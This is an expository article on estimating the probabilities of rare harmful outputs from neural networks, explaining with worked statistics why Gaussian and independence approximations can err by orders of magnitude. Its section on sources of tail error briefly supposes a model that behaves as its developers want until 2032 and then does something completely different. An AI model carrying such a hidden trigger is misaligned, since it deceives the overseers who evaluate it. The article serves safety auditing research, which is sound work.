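# Why Gaussian and independence approximations can fail when estimating rare harmful outputs of neural networks

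## The estimation problem and the two approximations

Low-probability estimation means estimating the probability that a machine-learning model's output has a given property, when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. The property is usually one developers hope never to see, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis or a plan that would cause large-scale harm. Such an output may never appear in testing, so researchers have tried to calculate its probability from the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. They simplify the calculation with two approximations. One replaces an unknown distribution inside the network with a normal (Gaussian) distribution that has the same mean and variance, and the other treats parts of the network's internal state as statistically independent. Both can describe typical behaviour well and still misestimate a probability of 10^-9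 by several orders of magnitude.

### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x), and an input distribution D, which is a fully specified probability distribution that the inputs come from. A yes-or-no property C takes the value 1 if the output has the feature of concern and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

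P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), for x ~ D.

Every such probability depends on D. The same network might produce a harmful output with probability 10^-9 on random strings of English words and 10^-2 on prompts from a determined attacker, and neither figure is the probability that the network misbehaves in general. The property C can be complex. To formalise "the model writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton propose asking a second language model whether the code has a bug. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a theoretical post from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, takes C to be a "catastrophe detector" that is itself a neural network. M and C together then form one larger network whose output is 0 or 1.

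A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. The activation at a layer is the vector of values the network computes there for that input. The model uses the last activation to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and under argmax decoding it outputs the token with the highest logit. For example, if the vocabulary were just "the", "house" and "tree", with logits of 5.3, 2.0 and −6.1 on some input, the model would output "the". Suppose "tree" is the target token, meaning the one whose probability we want to estimate. The gap between its logit and the highest of the others is −6.1 − 5.3 = −11.4. Ignoring ties, the model outputs "tree" exactly when this gap is positive. The rare event is therefore defined by a number that the network computes on every input, including the many where it doesn't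 output "tree".

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem geometrically. The activations that make the model output the target token form a region of activation space, and the problem is to find the probability that a random input's activations fall in that region. For the small transformers used in both papers, the space has 512 dimensions.

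With argmax decoding, the model is deterministic and only the input is random. Other work, such as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), fixes one prompt and samples the model's tokens. The difference matters little for the formal problem because we can count the random bits used for sampling as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) remarked in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work with Wu.

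### Why counting fails

The obvious method is to draw n inputs, run the model on each, and report the fraction of harmful outputs. If the true probability of a harmful output is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). With a million samples, the chance of seeing at least one is about one in ten thousand if p is 10^-10, and one in 10^14 if p is 10^-20. The count is almost certainly zero in both cases, so we can't use it to tell the two probabilities apart, even though they differ by a factor of ten billion. Seeing no harmful outputs in n samples supports an upper bound on p on the order of 1/n, but nothing tighter.

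Sampling error shrinks slowly as the number of runs n grows. A harmful output occurs on average once every 1/p runs, and one occurrence is too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of the observed fraction, relative to p, is about 1/√(np), so estimating a probability of 10^-9 to within ten per cent takes about 10^11 runs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that users may query a model billions of times a day. At that volume, a failure with probability 10^-9 per query happens regularly, even though a test of ordinary size would not have revealed it. The inputs can also shift between testing and use, through deliberate attack or ordinary change, so inputs that were one in a billion can become common.

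Importance sampling, a well-known improvement on plain sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event common, then weights each hit by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The result is correct on average, but the method requires finding inputs that produce the harmful output, which is not always feasible. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular output, such as 256 zeros. Yet we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the bits as fair coin flips, which gives 2^-256, or about 10^-77. This estimate comes from an argument about how the function works and requires no example of the event.

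### The Gaussian approximation

Suppose a thousand random inputs give gaps between the logit of "tree" and its best rival with a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold at zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution has about 10^-9 of its probability beyond that point. This calculation gives an estimate from a thousand runs, whereas counting would need billions. Wu and Hilton's simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is essentially this calculation. They call the general approach activation extrapolation. It fits a distribution to sampled activations or logits, then estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail, the region far from the centre.

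A more ambitious version, described in the Alignment Research Center's post, runs no inputs through the network. It starts with a Gaussian over the inputs and carries it through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, the method computes the mean and covariance (a table of how each pair of values varies together) of the layer's output, then replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. A nonlinear layer typically turns a Gaussian into something else, so each replacement loses some accuracy. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution gives to the outcome "catastrophe".

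The Gaussian with the matching mean and covariance is the best Gaussian fit by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this divergence is an average over outcomes, so those with probability 10^-9 barely affect it. The Alignment Research Center raises this worry about a related method in the same post: a feature that tracks lethality might matter greatly for the probability of catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling typical inputs, so a fit that minimises this divergence gains little by including it.

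### The presumption of independence

The other approximation is the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if we later find a connection. The name comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which credits the idea to earlier work by the mathematician Terence Tao.

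Christiano and colleagues' main example comes from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by two. Together, the known corrections raise this estimate by about 30 per cent, and the corrected figure agrees with experiment. The same method gives the same initial estimate for x and x + 1, and assuming independence again gives infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Nothing in the calculation shows which of the two estimates is reliable. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account for chance but not for the possible discovery of a connection that everyone had missed, and they present the result as a best guess, open to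 revision.

The Gaussian approximation and the presumption of independence are closely related. A distribution's shape can be described by a sequence of numbers called cumulants, which begins with the mean and variance and continues with terms for skewness, heaviness of the tails and so on. Joint cumulants do the same for several quantities at once. The third-order joint cumulant, for example, measures an interaction among three quantities that their pairwise covariances miss. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second order are all zero, so assuming that activations are jointly Gaussian means presuming that they interact only in pairs. Christiano and colleagues defend this as a default because, for a given covariance, the Gaussian has maximum entropy (roughly, it assumes the least), and because it is unclear in which direction real quantities would depart from it. They consider it better than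 nothing, but do not think it is the right guess.

A small example shows what each level of approximation misses. Suppose z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network multiplies z by itself. If one treats the two factors as independent, the estimated mean of the product is 0 × 0 = 0. Tracking covariances gives the correct value, 1. Estimates for products of more factors can be wrong in the same way unless one tracks higher-order cumulants, which takes more computation as the order increases.

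Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition applies the presumption directly to sampled activations. It first whitens them, using a linear change of coordinates that makes their components uncorrelated with unit variance. It then splits each activation into two uncorrelated pieces and pairs every first piece with every second piece, so n real activations yield n² synthetic ones, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 samples. This pairing is valid if the two pieces are independent, but Parulekar and Liu point out that whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated pieces are always independent if they are jointly Gaussian, but not in general.

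An example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose that researchers examine a network's internals and find that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, each with probability 10^-6. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^-18. Estimating it by counting catastrophes would take around 10^18 samples, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. That gives only one expected hit per condition, so a careful experimenter would want a few hundred times more. The method also draws on what the network actually computes, and it never requires anyone to produce the catastrophe. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that tracking cumulants beats sampling on simple networks with random weights, and by a growing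 margin as the true probability falls. Whether the approach carries over to trained networks depends on how far the assumptions hold in the tail.

### Relative error and its direction

An absolute error of 0.001 is harmless when the true probability is 0.3, but when the true probability is 10^-9, the error is a million times larger than the probability itself. The relevant measure for rare events is therefore relative error, the size of the error compared with the true probability. An approximate distribution can match the true one to within 0.001 on the probability of every event and still be wrong by a factor of a million on the rare event of interest.

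Wu and Hilton score estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio p/q, whereas under squared error an estimate of 10^-10 for a true probability of 10^-100 would score as nearly perfect. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. At a factor of a thousand, the penalties are about 6 and 992.

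That asymmetry reflects the different consequences of the two errors. An underestimate of risk, or anti-conservative error, can lead a developer to release a system that is more dangerous than it appears. An overestimate, or conservative error, can lead to false alarms and misdirected auditing effort, according to Parulekar and Liu. They suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side. But a tendency to overestimate does not make an estimate an upper bound, which is a number that the true probability is shown not to exceed, either with certainty or at a stated confidence. A method that has overestimated on past cases may underestimate on the next.

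### Three sources of tail error

The Gaussian approximation can get the shape of a single distribution wrong. In the "tree" example, the Gaussian gave a probability of 10^-9. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and gives about 10^-4. If the true distribution were Laplace, the Gaussian estimate would be too low by five orders of magnitude. If instead the gap could never be more than four standard deviations from its mean, the true probability would be zero and the Gaussian estimate would be too high. Hilton said in his talk that when he and Wu modelled logits as Gaussian, the model fitted the body of the distribution but did not capture the tails.

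An independence approximation can be wrong even when it models each part perfectly. If one cause always triggers the three one-in-a-million conditions together, the probability that all three occur is 10^-6, but multiplying their probabilities gives 10^-18, which is too low by a factor of a trillion. If the conditions are mutually exclusive, the true probability is zero and the product overstates it.

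Finally, the harmful output may come from a mechanism that never operates in the sample. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet. Until then it behaves exactly as its developers want, and after that it does something completely different. Activations recorded on today's documents include none from the second behavior. A distribution fitted to them could have the right shape and the right dependence between variables for the whole sample, yet still tend to underestimate the probability of harmful outputs. Checking it against the same sample would not reveal the size of the error.

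## Probability theory: where the Gaussian approximation stops being accurate

The usual reason for expecting a Gaussian is the central limit theorem, which applies to the sum of n independent random variables with the same distribution and a finite variance. If we subtract the sum's mean and divide by its standard deviation, the distribution of the result approaches the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 as n grows. A neural network's logit is a weighted sum of many activation values (512 in the small transformers that Wu and Hilton studied), but these values depend on one another, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Even when all the theorem's conditions hold, the Gaussian approximation can have very large relative errors in the tail.

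F_n(x) is the probability that the standardised sum of n terms is at most x, and Φ(x) is the same probability under the normal distribution. The central limit theorem implies that F_n(x) approaches Φ(x) for each fixed x as n grows. The true tail probability beyond six standard deviations therefore approaches the Gaussian one, but the theorem doesn't determine how large n must be for the two to be close. If the threshold increases without bound as n grows, the theorem implies only that both tail probabilities go to zero, so one could be 10^-9 when the other is 10^-15.

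### The Berry–Esseen bound

The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, says how fast the two distributions approach each other. If each summand X has mean 0, variance 1 and a finite third absolute moment β = E|X|³, then for every x and every n

|F_n(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cβ/√n,

where C is the same constant for all distributions. Mathematicians have spent decades reducing C. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities*, proved the bound with C = 0.4748, and He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use 0.4690. Esseen showed that C cannot be smaller than about 0.4097. He and Cheng prove that this smallest value works once n exceeds a threshold of 2 × exp(10^17), a number with some 4 × 10^16 digits. Whether it works for every n is still an open problem.

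For rare events the exact constant hardly matters, because the theorem limits absolute error. Since β is never less than 1, the bound is at least 0.469/√n, and getting it below 10^-9 requires about 2.2 × 10^17 summands, or 1.7 × 10^17 with Esseen's 0.4097. Even then, if the estimate were 10^-9, the true probability could be anywhere between zero and twice that.

The bound is loose in the tail because the same bound must also hold at the centre. The number of heads in n coin flips is a whole number, so its distribution function rises in steps. The steps near the middle have a height of about 0.8/√n, and any smooth curve must differ from the distribution function by at least half that height somewhere. Other versions of the theorem give bounds that shrink away from the centre in proportion to 1/(1 + |x|³). At six standard deviations this divides the bound by 217, but the constants proved for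 these versions are larger than 0.47. With a constant of about 30, which is known to suffice for identically distributed summands, the bound there is three or four times smaller than the original. The Gaussian tail falls much faster than 1/|x|³.

### Cramér's moderate deviations

Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who worked on insurance throughout his career, needed to know about relative error. An insurer's total payout is a sum of many claims, and its risk of ruin lies in the tail of that sum. Cramér later recalled that for such problems it was not enough to know that a distribution was approximately normal, since he also needed the size of the error. He gave his answer in a paper of 1938, which Hugo Touchette has translated as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 2018). It concerns the ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail,

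(1 − F_n(x)) / (1 − Φ(x)),

when x may grow with n.

Cramér assumes that the average of e^(hX) is finite for every h in some interval around zero. This requires the tails of X to fall at least exponentially fast. Under that condition, and for x > 1 that is small compared with √n/log n, he shows that the ratio is approximately

exp[ (x³/√n) × (c₀ + c₁(x/√n) + c₂(x/√n)² + …) ].

The coefficients come from the cumulants of a single summand. If σ² is its variance and γ₃ and γ₄ are its third and fourth cumulants, then c₀ = γ₃/(6σ³) and c₁ = (σ²γ₄ − 3γ₃²)/(24σ⁶). The quantity γ₃/σ³ is the skewness of one summand, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. The skewness of the standardised sum is smaller by a factor of √n, so the first correction to the Gaussian tail is

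exp(skewness × x³/6),

with the skewness of the sum.

If the summands are skewed, this ratio stays near 1 only while x is small compared with n^(1/6), which is 2.2 for a hundred summands, 2.8 for 512, and 10 for a million. Further out, if the sum is skewed towards large values, the ratio goes to infinity in the upper tail and to zero in the lower tail. The Gaussian therefore underestimates the probability of extreme events on the side with the longer tail and overestimates it on the other side. For symmetric summands, c₀ is zero and the leading correction is exp(excess kurtosis × x⁴/24), where excess kurtosis is the standardised fourth cumulant and is positive when the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's.

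### One hundred exponential variables

We can see the size of these errors most easily in a case that we can calculate exactly. An exponential variable with mean 1, which can describe the waiting time between random events such as radioactive decays, has variance 1 and skewness 2. The sum of a hundred independent variables of this kind has mean 100, standard deviation 10 and skewness 0.2. It follows a gamma distribution, whose tail probabilities are easy to compute.

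The Gaussian approximation is accurate near the mean. The chance that the sum exceeds 110, one standard deviation above its mean, is 15.8 per cent, and the Gaussian gives 15.9. At two standard deviations, the true chance is 2.8 per cent and the Gaussian gives 2.3. Someone checking the fit against a few hundred samples would probably find it acceptable.

The true probability that the sum exceeds 160, six standard deviations above the mean, is 1.44 × 10^-7, or about one in seven million. The Gaussian gives 9.87 × 10^-10, about one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of 146. The true probability that the sum falls below 40, six standard deviations below the mean, is 1.21 × 10^-15. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, it gives the same 9.87 × 10^-10 here, which is too high by a factor of about 800,000. The same fit is therefore anti-conservative in the upper tail and conservative in the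 lower tail.

Correcting for skewness can still leave a large error. Cramér's first correction multiplies the Gaussian tail by exp(0.2 × 216/6) = exp(7.2), or about 1,340, when the right factor is 146, so an estimate that was 146 times too low becomes about nine times too high. Including the c₁ term reduces the multiplier to 52, which makes the estimate too low again. The next two terms give 248 and then 114, and the full series gives about 148. After only one or two terms, both the size and the direction of the remaining error depend on where the series is cut off.

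Adding more variables to the sum would improve the approximation, but slowly. The sum would need about 460,000 exponential variables for the Gaussian to come within ten per cent of the true upper tail probability at six standard deviations.

### Large-deviation rates

Cramér's paper also covers thresholds that grow in proportion to n, such as the chance that the average of n exponential variables exceeds 1.6. Touchette notes that mathematicians regard this as the first result of large-deviation theory. Let c be the distance from the mean to the threshold, measured in standard deviations of a single summand. Cramér shows, under a mild extra condition that later work removed, that the tail probability behaves like

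(b₀/√n) × e^(−nI(c)),

where b₀ depends on c but not on n. The function I(c) is now called the rate function. It depends on the whole distribution of the summands, while the corresponding exponent for a Gaussian is always c²/2.

For exponential variables, the rate is I(c) = c − ln(1 + c) = c²/2 − c³/3 + c⁴/4 − …. The Gaussian approximation keeps only the first term of this series, which is enough for small c. At c = 0.6, the true rate is 0.130 and the Gaussian rate is 0.180. With a hundred summands, the exponents are 13.0 and 18.0, and the difference of 5.0 accounts for the factor of 148 (e⁵) that the correction series approaches. In the lower tail, at c = −0.6, the true rate is 0.316, so the exponent is 31.6, while the Gaussian exponent is still 18.0.

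When the threshold for the average is fixed, the relative error of the Gaussian estimate grows exponentially with n, because n multiplies the difference in rates. The Gaussian estimate of the probability that the average of 200 exponential variables exceeds 1.6 is too low by a factor of about 22,000. Adding variables makes the approximation more accurate at a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, but a fixed threshold lies more standard deviations from the mean as n increases.

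The Gaussian approximation overestimates tail probabilities most severely when the variables have a limited range, as Cramér points out. In thirty coin flips, even all heads is no more than 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. The true probability of exceeding six standard deviations is therefore zero, but the Gaussian approximation gives 10^-9.

### Heavy tails

Exponential variables satisfy Cramér's condition. Many distributions do not, because their tails fall only as a power of x, so no correction series of this kind exists for them. A standard example is Student's t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped. When it is rescaled to have variance 1, its probability of exceeding two standard deviations is 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the Gaussian. Its probability of exceeding six is about 2.9 × 10^-4, nearly 300,000 times the Gaussian figure. This is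 one reason to try a Student-t instead of a Gaussian when fitting a language model's activations.

The distribution of a sum of many such variables is close to Gaussian near its centre, since the central limit theorem needs only a finite variance. The approximation fails in the far tail, where a single very large variable can push the sum past the threshold. For a hundred of these variables, six standard deviations of the sum is 60. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 60 is about 3.4 × 10^-7, already more than 300 times the Gaussian estimate of the chance that the sum does.

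A heavy tail makes the Gaussian anti-conservative. Unlike skewness, it can do so on both sides at once.

### Errors in the fitted parameters

Even when a quantity really is Gaussian, its mean and standard deviation are in practice estimated from a sample, and small errors in them can make the estimated probability far out in the tail much too low or too high. Suppose the threshold appears to lie six standard deviations from the mean. If the true standard deviation is five per cent larger than the fitted one, the true distance is 5.71 standard deviations, and the probability is 5.5 × 10^-9 instead of 9.9 × 10^-10, more than five times as high. If the true standard deviation is five per cent smaller, the probability is about seven times lower.

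More data reduces this source of error. With a thousand samples from a Gaussian, the typical error in the standard deviation is about 2.2 per cent, which changes the tail estimate at six standard deviations by a factor of about 2.2. With about 75,000 samples, the error in the tail estimate falls to about ten per cent. Counting would need 10^11 samples for the same accuracy, which explains much of the appeal of fitting a distribution, but the fit is this accurate only if the distribution's shape is known.

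A thousand samples may not be enough to show that a distribution isn't Gaussian. For example, the sum of thirty Laplace variables is symmetric with an excess kurtosis of 0.1, and its probability of exceeding six standard deviations is about 2.2 × 10^-8, or 22 times the Gaussian value. But the excess kurtosis measured from a thousand Gaussian samples has a standard error of about 0.15, so a measured value of 0.1 would be ordinary for a Gaussian. The undetected error in the shape changes the estimated tail probability by a factor ten times as large as the typical error in the standard deviation does.

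### Edgeworth and saddlepoint corrections

At least for light tails, statisticians can often still calculate tail probabilities very accurately if they apply the Gaussian approximation in the right place.

The most direct improvement, the Edgeworth expansion, uses cumulants to add correction terms to the normal distribution. Its first correction to the upper tail is (skewness/6) × (x² − 1) × φ(x), where φ is the normal density. These terms reduce the absolute error, but the estimates can still be very inaccurate far from the mean. For the sum of exponentials, the first correction raises the estimate of the upper tail from 9.9 × 10^-10 to 8.1 × 10^-9, which is still 18 times too low. In the lower tail, the same correction gives an impossible probability of −6.1 × 10^-9.

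Exponential tilting works better. It multiplies the probability of each value x by e^(sx) and rescales so that the total is 1. A positive s shifts weight towards large values, and one can choose s so that the mean of the tilted distribution equals the threshold. The rare event is then typical, and the Gaussian approximation is applied at the centre of the tilted distribution, where it is accurate. Undoing the weights gives the original probability. In the example, s = 0.375 turns an exponential variable with mean 1 into one with mean 1.6, so the tilted sum has a mean of 160. Cramér based his proof on this method, which he credits to the actuary Fredrik Esscher. Touchette notes that it is now common in rare-event simulation, where it provides the altered distribution for importance sampling.

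The saddlepoint approximation turns tilting into a formula. It starts from the cumulant generating function,

K(s) = ln E[e^(sX)],

whose series coefficients are the cumulants. To find the probability that the average of n mean-zero variables is at least w, one solves K′(s) = w for s and computes

u = s√(nK″(s)) and r = √(2n(sw − K(s))),

giving r the same sign as s. Lugannani and Rice's version of the approximation, published in 1980, is then

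P ≈ 1 − Φ(r) + φ(r)(1/u − 1/r).

For an exponential variable minus its mean, K(s) = −s − ln(1 − s). With w = 0.6, the solution is s = 0.375, which gives u = 6.00 and r = 5.10. The first part of the formula, 1 − Φ(r), is 1.708 × 10^-7. The remaining term subtracts 0.266 × 10^-7, leaving 1.442 × 10^-7, which is within 0.1% of the exact value. In effect, the formula changes the distance to the threshold from 6 standard deviations to 5.1 and then makes a small adjustment. It is equally accurate in the lower tail.

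| Method | Sum above 160 | Sum below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.44 × 10^-7 | 1.21 × 10^-15 |
| Gaussian | 9.87 × 10^-10 | 9.87 × 10^-10 |
| Gaussian plus first Edgeworth term | 8.1 × 10^-9 | −6.1 × 10^-9 |
| Gaussian times Cramér's first correction | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 7.4 × 10^-13 |
| Lugannani–Rice | 1.44 × 10^-7 | 1.21 × 10^-15 |

*The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables* (Niu, Ray Choudhury and Katsevich, 2024) shows that this accuracy extends beyond the example, by proving that the relative error of the Lugannani–Rice formula goes to zero as n grows. As in low-probability estimation, the motivation is that repeated sampling would take too much computation. Genetic studies can run millions of statistical tests at once, so each test must resolve a tiny probability. The theorem requires summands that are independent conditional on the data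 and have either exponentially falling tails or a limited range. The threshold for the average must also approach the mean as n grows, though it can do so at any speed. The trade-off for such general conditions is that the theorem gives no rate at which the error shrinks.

A related result in *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling* (2024) bounds the relative error for a finite number of summands. The bound is larger when the threshold is further into the tail and when the higher moments of the summands grow quickly. *Order Estimates for the Exact Lugannani-Rice Expansion* (2013) notes that the classical formula is strictly a statement about the limit of large n, although people in finance often use it as a practical approximation.

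Tilting also gives an upper bound. If the summands are independent and I(c) is correct, the probability that their average exceeds the threshold is at most e^(−nI(c)). For the exponential sum, this bound is 2.3 × 10^-6, about 16 times the true value.

### Applying the theory to a trained network

Both the formula and the bound require the cumulant generating function, which is hard to obtain for a trained network. Deriving it for exponential variables takes one line of algebra. But nobody has a formula for it when the variable is the gap between a target token's logit and the highest other logit, because that gap results from many layers of nonlinear computation on the input distribution.

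Estimating K(s) = log E[e^(sX)] from samples fails when the target token is too rare to appear in them, which is when the estimate is needed. Replacing the expectation with an average over the observed gaps makes K′(s) a weighted average of those gaps, so it can never exceed the largest of them. If the model has not produced the target token in the sample, every observed gap is negative, so the saddlepoint equation for a threshold of zero, K′(s) = 0, has no solution. The largest of a thousand draws from a Gaussian is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, well short of six.

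One can also calculate the first few cumulants by propagating them through the network's layers, which gives the first few terms of the series for K(s). These terms are enough only if the series converges quickly. In the exponential example, four terms still left an error of more than 20 per cent.

It is also unclear what to count as n in a neural network. The theorems describe sums of n independent variables, and their approximations become accurate as n grows. A logit is a sum over the coordinates of an activation, but those coordinates come from the same input and may rise and fall together. Whitening removes only their correlations, and Parulekar and Liu warn that the remaining non-Gaussian structure can bias estimates that assume independence. If one instead treats the logit gap as a single random variable, n is 1, and the central limit theorem does not constrain its distribution.

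An auditor can still use the theory to detect an unreliable Gaussian estimate, by measuring the skewness of the logit gap and inserting it into Cramér's first correction. At six standard deviations, a skewness of only 0.02 towards the threshold doubles the tail probability, and measuring a skewness that small takes well over 15,000 samples. A larger value is good evidence that the Gaussian estimate is unreliable, but a value near zero is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, since kurtosis or a higher cumulant may dominate that far from the mean.

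Researchers cannot tell from the theory alone whether a Gaussian estimate for a particular network will be too high or too low. Skewness towards the threshold and heavy tails make it too low, while skewness away from the threshold and a limited range make it too high. A trained network could have any of these features, and they could differ between target tokens in the same network. To find out, researchers need experiments on models small enough, or events common enough, that they can measure the true probability by other means.

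## Probability theory: how independence assumptions distort joint rare events

The errors in the last section concerned one quantity at a time. Other errors arise when a harmful output requires several events to occur together and we multiply their probabilities under the presumption of independence.

### Zero correlation without independence

Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relationship between two quantities. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y equal either X or −X, depending on a fair coin flip. The two cases cancel, so X and Y have zero correlation, yet they always have the same absolute value.

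X exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10^-5. In half of those cases Y equals X, so both exceed 4 with probability 1.6 × 10^-5. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 1.0 × 10^-9, which is too low by a factor of about 16,000. At a threshold of 6, the factor is 500 million.

Y is also exactly normal, so checking each variable separately would reveal no problem. Two variables can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian, and then zero correlation does not guarantee independence. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) use counterexamples to refute several common beliefs about correlation. They trace these beliefs to the naive assumption that all distributions behave like elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian.

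### The Fréchet bounds

If we know P(A) and P(B) but nothing about how A and B are related, we can be certain only that

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, though they go back to George Boole's work in the 1850s. The joint probability reaches the upper bound when the less likely event never happens without the other. For two rare events, it reaches the lower bound of zero when they never happen together.

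If two events each have probability 10^-4, their joint probability can be anything from 0 to 10^-4. Assuming independence gives 10^-8, which could be too low by a factor of up to 10,000. It could also be too high, by at most 10^-8 in absolute terms but by an unlimited factor.

The possible underestimate grows with the number of events. If k events each have probability p, assuming independence gives a joint probability of p^k, but the true value can be as high as p, so the estimate can be too low by a factor of up to 1/p^(k−1). With p = 10^-4, this factor is 10^4 for two events, 10^8 for three and 10^16 for five.

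Weak dependence also adds up. The exact joint probability is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …,

and independence replaces each conditional probability with the unconditional one. Suppose ten events have probability 0.1 each, and each is twice as likely once the earlier ones have happened. Nine of the ten factors are then too small by half, and the estimate of 10^-10 is 512 times too low.

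Even knowing the joint probability of every pair of events does not determine the probability that all of them occur. For example, two fair coin flips define three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Each has probability 1/2, and any two occur together with probability 1/4, as independence predicts. But any two imply the third, so all three occur together with probability 1/4, not 1/8. Similarly, three events of probability 10^-4 can be independent in every pair and still occur together with probability 10^-8, rather than the 10^-12 predicted by full independence.

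Dependence matters much less when any one of the events would be enough to cause harm. If two events each have probability 10^-4, the probability that at least one occurs is between 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-4, however they are related. This makes the sum of the probabilities (the union bound) a useful safety tool.

### Underestimation: a shared scale

Suppose a network computes two values on each input, X = SZ₁ and Y = SZ₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables and S is a shared scale. S is 1 with probability 0.99 and 3 with probability 0.01, as if one input in a hundred tripled all the activations. X and Y are uncorrelated, because the sign of one doesn't help predict the sign of the other.

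At scale 1, X exceeds 6 with probability 10^-9, which is small enough to ignore. At scale 3, X needs to be only two standard deviations above its mean, which has probability 0.0228. Therefore

P(X > 6) ≈ 0.01 × 0.0228 = 2.3 × 10^-4,

P(X > 6 and Y > 6) ≈ 0.01 × 0.0228² = 5.2 × 10^-6.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of X and Y gives 5.2 × 10^-8, which is too low by a factor of 100. The product includes the 0.01 twice, although X and Y share a single scale for each input. If five values shared the scale, the product would include 0.01 five times and be too low by a factor of 10^8.

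| Threshold for both | True probability | Product | True ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0263 | 0.0258 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.15 × 10^-3 | 6.3 × 10^-4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 8.5 × 10^-6 | 30 |
| 6 | 5.2 × 10^-6 | 5.2 × 10^-8 | 100 |

The independence assumption is accurate to within two per cent near the centre, so a test on typical values would support it. If the larger scale had probability 10^-6 instead of 0.01, a sample of a thousand inputs would almost certainly not include it, and the product of the marginal probabilities at a threshold of 6 would underestimate the joint probability by a factor of nearly a million.

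Fitting a Gaussian to the pair underestimates the joint probability far more than multiplying the exact probabilities does. The fitted Gaussian has a variance of 1.08 in each direction and no covariance. It gives the joint event a probability of 1.5 × 10^-17, which is too low by a factor of about 3 × 10^11. The dependence accounts for a factor of 100 of this error, and the heavy tails of X and Y individually account for the rest.

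Whitening does not fix the problem. X and Y are already uncorrelated with equal variances, so whitening just divides both by 1.04. A method that then recombines pieces of activations from different inputs will break up many of the pairs in which both values are large. The correlation between X² and Y², which is 0.15, can reveal the shared scale, but only if the sample contains enough inputs with a large scale.

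### Overestimation: a fixed length

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each activation vector to a fixed length, usually before a learned rescaling. For example, a vector of 16 values might have length 4 and be equally likely to point in any direction. Each value then has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two are uncorrelated, but the squares of all 16 must add up to 16.

Any given value exceeds 3 with probability 2.6 × 10^-4, so assuming independence gives a probability of 6.9 × 10^-8 that two particular values both exceed 3. The true probability is zero, because the squares of those two values alone would add up to more than 18.

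In a wider layer, the fixed length rules out only more extreme events. If 512 values form a vector of length √512, two of them can both exceed 6 but cannot both exceed 16. The constraint still makes joint events less likely at thresholds well below 16. If all directions are equally likely, multiplying the two values' separate probabilities of exceeding 6 gives nearly five times the true probability that both do.

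### The direction of the error

For any two events, the true joint probability divided by the independence estimate is

P(B | A) / P(B).

Assuming independence underestimates the joint risk when one extreme event makes the other more likely, and overestimates it when one makes the other less likely. The ratio of the true joint probability to the product of the individual probabilities is above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

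Whether assuming independence makes an estimate too high or too low depends on the event, so the assumption can cause both kinds of error for the same network. In the shared-scale example, suppose the harmful output requires X to exceed 6 while Y stays within 0.1 of zero. When X exceeds 6, the scale is almost always 3, which makes such a small Y less likely. Assuming independence therefore gives an estimate about three times too high.

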